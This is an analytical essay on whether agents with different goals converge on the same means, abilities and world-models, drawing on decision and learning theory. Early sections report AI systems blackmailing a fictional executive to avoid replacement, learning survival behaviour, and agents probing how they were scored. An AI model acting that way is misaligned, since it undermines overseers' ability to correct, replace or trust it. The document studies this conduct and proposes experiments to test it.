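Imitation is harder to rule out as an explanation than a leading prompt. Human writing contains many stories about people who fight over food and machines that refuse to be switched off. A model that has learned to continue such stories can act like an agent that has worked out why survival would help it reach its goals. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that their agents learned survival behavior from human writing.

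*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that what models read about AI affects how they behave. The researchers trained language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The scores measure bad behaviour in general, so we can't tell from them how much resource-seeking is imitation.

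Chin describes a similar result from Anthropic, which tested whether its Claude models would blackmail a fictional executive to avoid replacement. Training on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the models still faced the threat of replacement.

Imitation also matters for shared world-models. If two language models learned both their interest in resources and their concepts from the same writing, their agreement would be little evidence that shared instrumental goals had produced the shared concepts.

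### Varying the goal in a fixed environment

None of the experiments above directly tests whether agents with a wide range of final goals pursue the same means. The seven jobs in *Instrumental Choices* have different objectives, but each also has its own computer, files and tools, so the goal and the environment change together. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that such evidence does not establish convergence across final goals.

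The agents may not even have had different final goals. One that saves a team's budget and one that rescues an analysis might both have the final goal of completing whatever task a user gives them. Evidence from outside such tests can have the same limitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that agents in a real security incident seemed to be mainly seeking information about how they were scored. If agents share the goal of getting a good score, it would be unsurprising for them all to seek information about the scoring.

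A better experiment would follow the theorems' method and vary only the rewards. Researchers could place an agent in the building with two doors and tell it what each of the four rooms is worth. The right-hand door, which keeps three rooms available, is best in 18 of the 24 possible rankings of the rooms. An agent that works out which means serve its goal should go right in those 18 cases and left in the other 6. An agent that goes right all 24 times would seem even more inclined to keep its options open, but it would be following a habit and would miss the best room in 6 cases.

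A fuller test could use one simulated workplace and several dozen final goals. Money and computing power should help with many goals and be useless for others, and a few goals should require the agent to let itself be shut down. If the workplace is small enough, researchers can calculate the best policy for each goal beforehand. They can then check whether the agent gathers more of a resource when its goal calls for more, instead of only counting how often it gathers any.

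The prompt would state the goal without mentioning the means. Researchers could also give the resources invented names, such as "dax" for "energy", to avoid associations with stories about hunger. Swapping the names of a useful and a useless resource would show whether the agent was responding to the resource or to the word.

A model prompted to make paperclips may make them only as a way of following instructions, and better wording can't fix this problem. Researchers would therefore also need to train separate agents from scratch, each with a different reward function and none with any human text. If those agents gathered the same resources, imitation of people could not be the reason. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, since a small agent might fail to gather a useful resource because it never learned how to use it.

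## Does wanting the same means require the same abilities?

Someone can want a means without being able to use it, as when a baker who can't drive wants a van and hires a driver. The claim that agents who want the same means need the same abilities therefore requires an argument. *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled on the forum LessWrong, gives the most direct one.

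### Common subtasks

The argument starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method of learning or search does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, tailcalled describes a test with questions such as "2+2" and "3*2". A program that answers correctly scores well if each right answer earns a point, and badly if each right answer loses one. An average over all possible tasks includes both marking schemes, so the program's good and bad scores cancel out.

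In practice, correct arithmetic helps people far more often than it hurts them, so it is worth learning. More generally, tailcalled argues that real problems share subtasks, and that general intelligence consists of the methods for solving those subtasks. If every goal needed its own method, nothing could be generally intelligent. Gaining money or power is a subtask of many strategies, so tailcalled expects almost any highly capable system to be good at it.

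Agents that want the same means need the same abilities only to the extent that their subtasks are similar. As tailcalled admits, "acquire resources" is not a basic action and needs a lot of supporting thought. A fisherman and a tax lawyer both acquire money, but their skills have little in common, so they face the same subtask only if we describe it vaguely.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

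Suppose two learners see the first two lamps in a row of three and have to guess whether the third is on. One always guesses that it matches the second lamp, and the other always guesses that it doesn't. Eight rows are possible, and each learner is right for four of them. But if a single switch controls all three lamps, only two rows can occur, and the first learner is right every time.

David Wolpert proved the first of these theorems. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that giving every problem equal weight is a way to prove things, not a description of the world. A method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it meets. Even if some problems are more common than others, the common ones might suit a rival method. For example, if each lamp always differed from the one before, the second learner would win. So tailcalled has to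 assume that real tasks share particular regularities, and that capable agents have methods that fit them.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all search methods do equally well on average over a finite set of problems if and only if the problems are equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". A set is closed under permutation if shuffling which solution gets which score, in any of its problems, always gives a problem in the set. They argue that the kinds of problem people care about are unlikely to meet this condition.

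However, the counting argument for instrumental convergence uses sets that meet that condition. In the example of the robot between two doors, the set contains all 24 ways of assigning four rewards to four rooms. Suppose the robot doesn't know the rewards but can check the rooms by camera, one at a time. It needs 2.5 looks on average to find the best room, whatever order it chooses, so no search skill helps across the 24 cases. The right-hand door is still the better choice in 18 of them because of the building's layout. Agents can therefore converge on a means without sharing any skill at finding what they want, so the theorems about power-seeking are not enough to support tailcalled's argument.

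### Go, factoring and simplicity

In the comments on the post, Logan Zoellner objected that simplicity, not instrumental convergence, is the root of general intelligence. His example of a generally intelligent system is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can express. Zoellner imagines an algorithm that runs on an abstract computer and has to win at Go and factor large integers. The two tasks have no subgoals in common, and the algorithm has no real-world resources to acquire. He claims that an algorithm that favours simplicity would still beat one that tried all possible programs.

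In reply, tailcalled points out that different games of Go have a lot in common. They all start from the same empty board, and patterns such as "ladders" recur in many positions, so a program can reuse what it has learned. None of this helps with factoring, and people use basically distinct algorithms for the two tasks, though both need computing power. tailcalled also says that AIXI would do worse than a program that identified its task and then ran the right specialised method.

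Experiments support Zoellner's account of how one learner can cover unrelated fields. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) took tables of data on subjects such as advert clicks and airline delays and turned each row into an image, with one pixel per column. They then trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, to predict the labels. The networks did well even though neighbouring pixels had no special connection, and a preference for simple solutions explains almost all of that success. Language models favour simple sequences even before training, when their parameters are random.

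But a preference for simplicity helps only if the world is simple in the way that preference assumes. Goldblum and colleagues themselves describe simplicity as a structure that real datasets share, and Wolpert points out that a preference for short programs is an assumption about which problems occur. Which programs are short also depends on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI can misbehave drastically if its reference machine, which acts as its programming language, is badly chosen. Zoellner's explanation therefore also relies on shared structure, though of a much more general kind than a shared subgoal.

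The claim that a specialist would beat AIXI is plausible too. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a car system that starts with knowledge of roads would drive much more safely than AIXI, which starts with none. But Zoellner compared AIXI with blindly trying every program, not with a specialist. Somebody also has to find the specialised methods for Go and factoring, and they may use a general learner to do so.

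Zoellner's objection shows that the title of tailcalled's post is too strong, because a learner can be general without any shared subgoals. But it doesn't support the inference to shared abilities. Two agents could start with the same preference for simplicity and learn in the same way, but if one learned Go and the other learned factoring, their skills might not overlap at all.

### Two surveys and a map

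Information is the means that seems most likely to bring a shared ability with it. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it decides. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931, as Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024). In symbols:

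E[max over actions a of E(U | a, result)] ≥ max over actions a of E(U | a)

On the left, the agent picks the best action after seeing the result, while on the right it has to pick the same action for every possible result.

Suppose a farmer knows that one of her two fields is fertile, but each is equally likely to be the fertile one. She can plant only one field, and a crop is worth 10 units in the fertile field and nothing in the other.

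| Plan | North is fertile | South is fertile | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant north | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Plant south | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Survey the soil, then plant the fertile field | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The survey is worth 5 units to her. The last row takes the best entry from each column, so its average is at least as high as any other row's. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) uses this reasoning to show that perfect information never leaves a decision-maker worse off.

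A miner in the same district knows that one of two hills holds copper worth 10 units, and she can dig in only one. Her table has the same numbers as the farmer's, and a survey of the rock is also worth 5 units to her. But the farmer's soil report is worth nothing to her, because it would leave the chance of copper at one half for each hill. Good's theorem applies to both women, but their surveys share no content.

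Now suppose a flood has washed out one of the two roads out of town. Neither woman knows which, and each will lose the whole season if she takes the wrong road. With only her own survey, each can expect 5 units. With a map showing which road is open, each gets 10. The map is worth 5 units to each, and this time they want exactly the same information.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a general test that separates the two cases, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An observation can be valuable for a decision only if, given what the agent already observes, the diagram connects it to a payoff that the decision affects. The soil connects to the harvest but not to the copper, while the state of the roads connects to both.

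Even free information can do harm if certain conditions fail. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists several, including that the agent's choice must not affect how likely the possible states of the world are. Other people's reactions can also make information harmful. If the farmer's landlord sees the soil report and charges 6 units more for the fertile field, the farmer ends up with 4 units instead of the 5 she could expect without a survey. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can also harm an agent that is unsure of the probabilities and judges each plan by the worst of them, unless the agent is free to ignore the information.

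The most important condition for the link to abilities is that the agent can turn a result into a better choice. Good's proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and then picks the best action. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the proof to agents with uncertain evidence, but they too must update in a particular way. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) gives a version for agents that act over time and calls it a simple case of Blackwell's theorem, a more general result about comparing sources of information. So the theorem shows what an agent gains from information if it can use that information, but can't show that the agent has that ability.

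### Borrowed tools and knowledge

A lever multiplies force whether someone wants to free a cart or break into a tomb, because the law that governs it relates forces to distances regardless of the user's purpose. Any tool that serves many goals must rely on regularities that hold whatever the user wants. If a lever worked only when the user wanted to free a cart, it would be useless for breaking into a tomb.

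The same is true of algorithms, which tailcalled counts among the things that agents converge on. Convolutional networks are useful for many image tasks because of how light interacts with the world, and light behaves the same way whether the user is looking for tumours or counting sheep. The experiment with airline delays suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since those tables have nothing to do with light. But the other part, a preference for simple solutions, doesn't depend on the user's goal either.

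A tool has to fit the regularity it relies on, but its user doesn't have to know about that regularity. Bakers raised bread with yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. An apprentice can copy a knot movement by movement without knowing why it holds. The farmer and the miner can buy the same model of lorry, or the miner can borrow the farmer's. They can also borrow knowledge. If an agronomist tells the farmer "north", she gets all 5 units of the survey's value without learning any soil chemistry.

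Abilities that an agent copies or hires from others are less reliable when conditions change. A knot that holds in hemp rope may slip in nylon, and an apprentice who has only copied the movements won't know what to alter. A lorry owner who can't do her own repairs depends on a mechanic being nearby and charging a fair price. Understanding therefore has instrumental value too, but an agent has to weigh that value against the time and effort of learning, and may reasonably decide to hire the mechanic instead.

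Some AI researchers want machines to divide their labour in the same way. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that developers should build the best specialists they can and combine them where necessary. Training one model on several tasks can help if the tasks share an underlying structure, but can hurt if they compete for the model's limited capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which is less convincing because the theorems give every possible problem equal weight and the real world doesn't. Their argument from limited capacity doesn't depend on the theorems.

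Yann LeCun, one of the co-authors, had already called general intelligence an illusion in a public dispute with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but replied that a general system is one that could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Even if Hassabis is right, two such systems that want the same tool may both be able to learn how it works without either having a reason to.

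### Which abilities follow

To benefit from a means, an agent needs some way to use it, even if that is only a habit or a request to someone else. Which other abilities it needs depends on what others can supply.

| Means | What the farmer and the miner both need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the roads | Following the map, or a driver who can | Knowing how to survey roads |
| Lorry | Driving it, or telling a driver where to go | Knowing how an engine works |
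| Survey of her own site | Acting on the result | Knowing how to test soil or rock |
| Money | Finding something worth buying | Earning it in the same trade |

If the two women lived in a remote valley with no mechanic, both would have to learn to maintain their lorries, and they would learn much the same things because the engines work the same way. But isolation would give the farmer no reason to learn about copper. Agents that have to do without help therefore need similar abilities where they use the same tools, while their other abilities still differ as much as their goals do.

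A general-purpose agent, however, has a use for both surveys if its owner may tell it to farm this year and mine the next. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) supports this by proving that information becomes more valuable to an agent when the agent takes on another decision problem. A general-purpose agent must also be able to work out which means suit each new goal, while a specialist with one fixed routine doesn't need this ability. Later proofs address whether competence this broad requires a world-model. Two general-purpose agents with a similar range of tasks would probably need many of the same abilities, but mainly because each has so many goals of its own.

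## Must an agent that can reach many goals have a model of its world?

An agent that has to find means to each new goal seems to need a way to predict what its actions will do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he proposed that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can come from agents that sense and react in a continuous loop, without learning explicit representations of their surroundings. For example, someone crossing a stream on stepping stones can look for the next stone each time, without a map of the stream in her head.

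Developers have since built many "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without a built-in component for predicting the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, accept that such agents can generalise across a wide range of tasks, which they see as support for Brooks. They also cite growing evidence that these agents learn a world-model anyway, in a form that nobody designed. Theorists have been trying for more than fifty years to prove that a successful agent must have a world-model.

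### A locked gate as a model

The best-known attempt is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They hoped it would show how a brain must work, because an animal has to regulate many things to survive. In one of their examples, a cow stands in a stream of ice-cold air, and its blood temperature rises without falling first. Nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its body reacts before the blood cools. A body that acts in advance might well contain some model of what cold air does.

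In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a regulator and the system it controls jointly produce an outcome. At an airport, for example, the control tower is the regulator, and the aircraft's positions and fuel levels are part of the system. They count a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero if the same outcome occurs every time.

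Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could make outcomes more predictable by choosing one response more often and the other less, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore always produces the same outcome in a given state. If several actions would produce that outcome, the simplest optimal regulator always uses the same one. Its action is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system.

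This definition is too weak, because a function can have the same value for every input. A gatekeeper who has to keep everyone out of a garden can lock the gate without ever checking who is outside. The outcome is perfectly predictable, and it would be hard to find a simpler regulator. Her action is still a function of who is outside, since it is "locked" for everybody, so by this definition she is a model of the town's population. Richens and colleagues make the same objection and don't accept a fixed response to each state as meaningful evidence of a model.

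In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. A regulator that just copied the state into its output would count as a model of the system, even a very complex one. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, because a heating system that froze the pipes every night would meet it.

Conant and Ashby's paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, but readers still dispute whether it proves what its title claims. Conant and Ashby themselves remark that "model" can be defined in so many ways that one could seemingly make their title true just by choosing a suitable definition. In *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in machines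 and simulations, has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They think a similar intuition can still be defended, but in a different way.

### Remembering the chance of rain

In Wentworth's repair, the regulator sees only evidence about the system's state. The posterior is the probability of each possible state given that evidence. If an optimal regulator doesn't vary its behaviour needlessly, it acts as if it calculated the posterior and chose its action from that alone. Wentworth proves this for regulators that maximise expected utility, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* covers regulators with imperfect knowledge that minimise entropy. But a regulator can act this way without calculating a posterior, for instance by following a fixed rule that maps evidence directly to actions.

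To rule this out, Wentworth splits the evidence into two rounds and makes the regulator store information between them. Suppose a caretaker reads a barometer in the evening and leaves herself a short note. In the morning she learns the cost of covering the hay, and she loses 100 units if rain falls on uncovered hay. If covering always costs 50, she only has to write "cover" or "don't cover". If the cost could be anything from 1 to 99, she needs to know the chance of rain. At a cost of 35, for example, she should cover the hay if the chance is 40% but not if it is 30%, so the two chances need different notes. Two barometer readings that imply the same chance of rain never call for different decisions, so the shortest adequate note records only that chance.

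The general result has four conditions. The regulator must choose optimally, keep earlier information until it decides, and store as little as possible. Also, for any two different posteriors, there must be some later information under which the best actions differ. The regulator's stored information then corresponds one to one with the posterior, although the encoding can take any form.

The last condition fits general-purpose agents well, because an agent that doesn't yet know which goal it will have to serve must keep any information that could matter to one of its possible goals. But no real agent makes perfect decisions with the smallest possible memory, so a proof about real agents needs weaker assumptions.

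### Betting on a sticking door

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent, but not that it is perfect or has any particular design. The agent takes a goal as part of its input and can base its actions on everything that has happened so far. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

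The simplest goals require the agent to be in a certain state, or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also combine several of these as subgoals that the agent must meet in order. The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*, written n. A goal can also include alternatives, such as either repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

The agent's *regret* is how far its success falls short of the best possible on the same task. Richens and colleagues express this as a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could achieve. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

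The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot pushes a door that sticks and opens on 30% of pushes. Its goal is either to press a green button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or to press a red button and then have the door open more than k times in ten pushes. The first button it presses commits it to one alternative.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
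|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Red |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

An optimal robot switches from red to green when k reaches 3. Dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives 0.3, the probability that the door opens. Anyone who can give the robot goals and see which button it presses first can find this probability without looking inside the robot or watching the door. The same method works for every state, action and outcome, so it can recover all the environment's transition probabilities.

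A less competent robot gives a less accurate estimate. If δ is 0.4, the robot may already press green when k is 2, because 38% is slightly more than 60% of 62%. The estimate then drops to 0.2.

A robot can do well at getting through the door by reacting to whatever state the door is in, which is the approach Brooks relied on. These questions rule out that approach because the robot has to choose a button before it makes any of the ten pushes. If it could practise beforehand, it might do well on the questions, but it would then have learned how often the door opens.

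### How accurate the model has to be

Write P for the true probability of a transition and P̂ for the estimate that someone can extract from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an agent has no regret (δ = 0) and can pursue goals with up to 51 subgoals, the error when P is 0.5 is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. A question about 25 pushes has 51 subgoals: the first button, plus two for each push, one for making it and one for its result. An agent whose failure rate is much higher (δ = 0.75) has the same error bound if it can pursue goals with up to 201 subgoals.

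For rare events, the error can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.01, the error can be as large as √(0.0198/50), or about 0.02, so an agent that thinks the event impossible could be within this limit. In 25 attempts, an event with a 1% chance will probably not happen at all, so the best bet is the same as for an event that never happens. To bring the limit down to a tenth of the true probability, the goals would need about 19,800 subgoals. Two competent agents could therefore both estimate the probabilities of ordinary events accurately but disagree about which unlikely events are possible.

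Richens and colleagues state their theorem for agents that are competent at every goal up to a certain depth, but the proof uses only a small set of questions. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. Asking about 25 attempts at each would take about 50,000 questions, a tiny share of the possible goals. This suggests how a system trained on enough simple tasks could learn what it needs for tasks it has never seen. The theorem also implies that if nobody can learn how an environment works well enough to predict it many steps ahead, no agent can guarantee low regret on long goals there, however it is trained.

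The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but it doesn't show that the agent plans with it. A table listing the right first action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. If a world-model is predictive information inside an agent, the table contains one, spread across its entries. The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests for readers who expect a world-model to be a distinct part that the agent consults.

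Richens and colleagues' result improves on the expected utility theorem that Omohundro relied on, because the probabilities in that theorem may be unrelated to the true probabilities. They point out that theorems of this kind can assign a utility function and beliefs even to a policy that acts at random. Their method recovers approximately correct probabilities from an agent's policy, which is possible only if the policy somehow reflects the environment.

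### Agents that look one step ahead

If n is 1, the bound places no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about myopic agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. Nobody can work out any limit on a particular transition's probability from a myopic agent, even an optimal one.

Suppose someone wants coffee from one of two unreliable machines and has time for only one attempt. She only needs to know which machine works more often. She would choose the left one whether it works 90% of the time and the right one 80%, or the left one 2% and the right one 1%. She knows how the machines compare, but not enough to predict what either will do. If she could instead choose between one attempt at the left machine and two at the right one, she would need to know more than which works more often.

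### Reading a model from a trained agent

Richens and colleagues tried out their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then used a simpler version of the questions, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. The average errors in the extracted probabilities included the following:

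| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

For comparison, an action with five equally likely outcomes gives each a probability of 0.2. The estimates improved with training and with longer goals, but increasing their depth beyond about 200 barely helped. Most of the remaining error presumably came from what the agents had learned, which longer goals can't correct.

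Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so none met the theorem's condition that δ be below 1 for every goal. The method still worked as long as average regret was fairly low, which is encouraging because real agents also fail at some goals.

However, the agents in this experiment planned with an explicit model learned from their training data. The questioner saw only their choices, so the experiment fairly tests whether someone can extract a model from a policy. It provides no evidence that a model-free agent would acquire a model. Support for that claim comes from the theorem, and an experiment with model-free agents would be a valuable check.

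### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

Many trained agents choose partly at random, and hardly any can see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that act at random, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2. An agent that answered every either-or question by tossing a coin would succeed half the time. Since the best possible success rate is at most 100%, its failure rate would never exceed 1/2, but its answers would reveal nothing. Below that limit, an agent must favour the better alternative when the difference is large enough. The estimates are less accurate than for an agent that never acts at random. With 25 attempts, a probability of 0.5 and no regret, the error can be about 0.18 instead of 0.1. Cifuentes compares this with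 tests for prime numbers, where a well-known randomised test relies on simpler mathematics than its deterministic counterpart.

Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. A choice between "at most 12 openings in 25 pushes" and "more than 12" covers over 33 million possible sequences of results, but a question with only two sequences is enough. If an agent prefers a bet on seven failures in a row to a bet on one success, but prefers the bet on one success to a bet on eight failures in a row, the probability of success must be between about 0.188 and 0.203. With these questions, the error shrinks faster with goal length than it does in the original bound.

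The result for partly hidden environments is less impressive than it sounds, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blindfolded robot could choose a button and then wander at random until it happened to have pushed the door 25 times. The robot needs knowledge only for its first choice. It might never know that it had reached its goal, because the goal refers to the door's real state, which the robot never sees. Cifuentes acknowledges that the theorem fails if the goals are defined only by what the agent can observe, and that it might also fail if the agent had to reach its goal quickly.

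*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) handles hidden states by testing the agent on future observations instead. Each test consists of a series of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets on whether it would observe that result. The agent's regret has to be low only on average over the tests, so it can fail badly at a few of them.

Suppose a result has an 80% chance and the agent bets against it with probability w. Its success rate is then 0.8 − 0.6w, and its regret is 0.75w. If its regret is no more than 0.06, it bets the wrong way at most 8% of the time. When the result has a 51% chance, betting the wrong way barely lowers the success rate. Low average regret therefore shows that an agent can predict the clear cases, but not whether it can predict those where the chances are nearly even.

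The same reasoning shows when an agent needs a memory. Suppose a robot is in a building with two floors whose corridors look the same. The next door leads to the kitchen with 90% probability on one floor and 10% on the other. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish between the floors, it must bet on the kitchen with the same probability on both, so any change that improves its results on one floor worsens them on the other. However it bets, its average regret over the two floors is 0.44. A robot with less regret than this on these bets must remember which floor it is on, or something from which it can work out the floor.

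Bets on whether a result is more likely than not still reveal only which side of one half its probability falls on, so a 60% chance and a 90% chance lead to the same bet. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to all such bets are not generally enough to recover the agent's predictions. A questioner can estimate them by letting the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varying that chance to find the point at which the agent switches. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. Varying the lottery's chances serves the same purpose as varying the price of the caretaker's cover. Unless the stakes vary, an agent needs to know only which outcome is likelier, not its probability.

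### Causes and might-have-beens

Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment. Richens and colleagues show that an agent needs strictly less causal knowledge to reach many goals in an environment that stays the same.

Suppose a thermometer's reading always matches the temperature of the room, and an agent knows how each of its actions affects both. It can reach any goal in that room whether it thinks the heat changes the reading or the reading heats the room. Having the second, mistaken belief matters only if something other than the agent's usual actions changes the reading or the temperature separately, such as a visitor breathing on the thermometer.

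Nayebi describes this limit using the levels of causal knowledge that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. If an agent's actions count as interventions in the environment, we can infer from its policy approximately what tends to happen when it takes them, but generally not what would have happened if it had done something else. For example, if two medicines each cure half of all patients, we can't tell from the cure rates whether they cure the same half or opposite halves. Two agents could therefore choose treatments equally well and still disagree about whether a patient who recovered on one medicine would have recovered on the other.

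### One final goal

The theorems of Richens, Cifuentes and Nayebi all assume an agent that is competent across many goals or bets, but the paperclip maximiser has only one final goal. An agent with one goal may not need a world-model. For example, a robot whose only goal is to reach a charger at the end of a corridor can follow the handrail every time. It will have no regret, and it needs no information about the rooms on either side.

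An agent with a single goal can still need a world-model if it has to reach many subgoals in varied circumstances. The caretaker's one final goal is to lose as little as possible, but the price of the cover changes, so she faces a different decision every morning. A machine making paperclips on a planetary scale would have to choose between mines, power stations and factories as conditions changed. If gathering resources helps with most final goals, most ambitious agents will face a long series of such choices, each resembling an either-or question.

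This argument is weaker for an agent with one final goal. The theorems require competence on each question, or on average over a fixed set, but such an agent only has to do well at its goal, so it can be very bad at subgoals it seldom needs. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. An agent with a single demanding goal therefore needs a model of the parts of the world where mistakes would seriously hurt its performance on that goal, and those parts may be a small fraction of the whole. How much they overlap for different goals is a separate question. Nayebi also derives a result about when two agents' memories must agree.

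### Somebody else's list of states

Like the theorems about power-seeking, these proofs start from a list of states that the agent didn't draw up. Richens and colleagues define every goal in terms of those states and recover the probabilities of moving between them. They say they want to recover the environment's real dynamics, not the agent's subjective model. Nayebi replaces hidden states with observations, but someone still has to list the possible observations and decide which results to ask about.

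A visitor could divide a city into numbered squares and ask a taxi driver hundreds of either-or questions about journeys between them. From her answers, the visitor could make an accurate table of how likely she is to get from one square to another within ten minutes. But the driver might think about landmarks, one-way streets and school hours, and never have thought about the squares before. Her answers would show that she can translate her knowledge into the visitor's terms, but not that she has any concept corresponding to a square.

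## When do different goals call for the same information?

Every agent is smaller than its world, so it has to treat many different situations as the same. A taxi driver can't remember every parked car, but she can remember which streets are closed. She has to keep the distinctions that affect how well she does her job, and she can drop the rest. Two agents with different goals will therefore store the same information only if their goals depend on roughly the same distinctions.

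### Merging states

In reinforcement learning, state abstraction means grouping states so that an agent can treat each group as a single state and still solve its problem. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the rules others had proposed for grouping states into one framework, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five types of abstraction. A strict rule merges two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities. A much looser rule merges them whenever the same action is best in both.

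Even the strict rule refers to rewards, so the agent's goal affects which states it can merge. Suppose the mushrooms in a wood are yellow or purple and edible or poisonous, in every combination. A cook can group them by edibility alone and a dyer by colour alone, but knowing whether a mushroom is edible gives no clue to its colour. Both can ignore which side of the tree it grew on. So agents can easily ignore the same details and still have nothing in common in the information they keep.

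### Being right about what matters

Predictive models can be selective too. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity should build a model that is accurate for its intended use, even if it is wrong about other things.

Their definition relies on value functions. A value function v gives each state a number, typically the reward that an agent can expect from there on. To evaluate a policy π, a planner repeatedly applies the Bellman operator, which looks one step ahead:

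T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here A is the action the policy picks in state s, r is its reward, S′ is the next state and γ is the discount rate. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every policy and value function in those sets.

For example, casting a net might bring up a cod, a crab or nothing. One fisher values a cod at 4 and a crab at 2. Another wants only crabs and values each at 10.

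| Model | Cod | Crab | Nothing | Value of a cast to the first fisher | Value of a cast to the second fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chances | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.6 | 3 |
| No crabs in the bay | 65% | 0% | 35% | 2.6 | 0 |

The first fisher can plan well with a model in which crabs don't exist. A model that serves both fishers has to put the chance of a crab at 30%, and then only a 50% chance of cod gives the first fisher the right value, so the two goals together rule out every wrong model. A third fisher who valued everything at twice the first fisher's figures would rule out no models that the first doesn't already.

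Grimm and colleagues prove this pattern in general. Adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and if all policies and all functions are included, only the true model is left. They also limit how many of a model's numbers remain free. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 1,900 free numbers. With one policy for each action and ten value functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, at most 1,000 are still free, and with twenty such functions, none are.

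A single final goal can produce many value functions, because a planner's value function changes as it improves its policy. But in some environments, all of these value functions are weighted sums of the same few functions, so a much simpler model is enough for the whole planning process.

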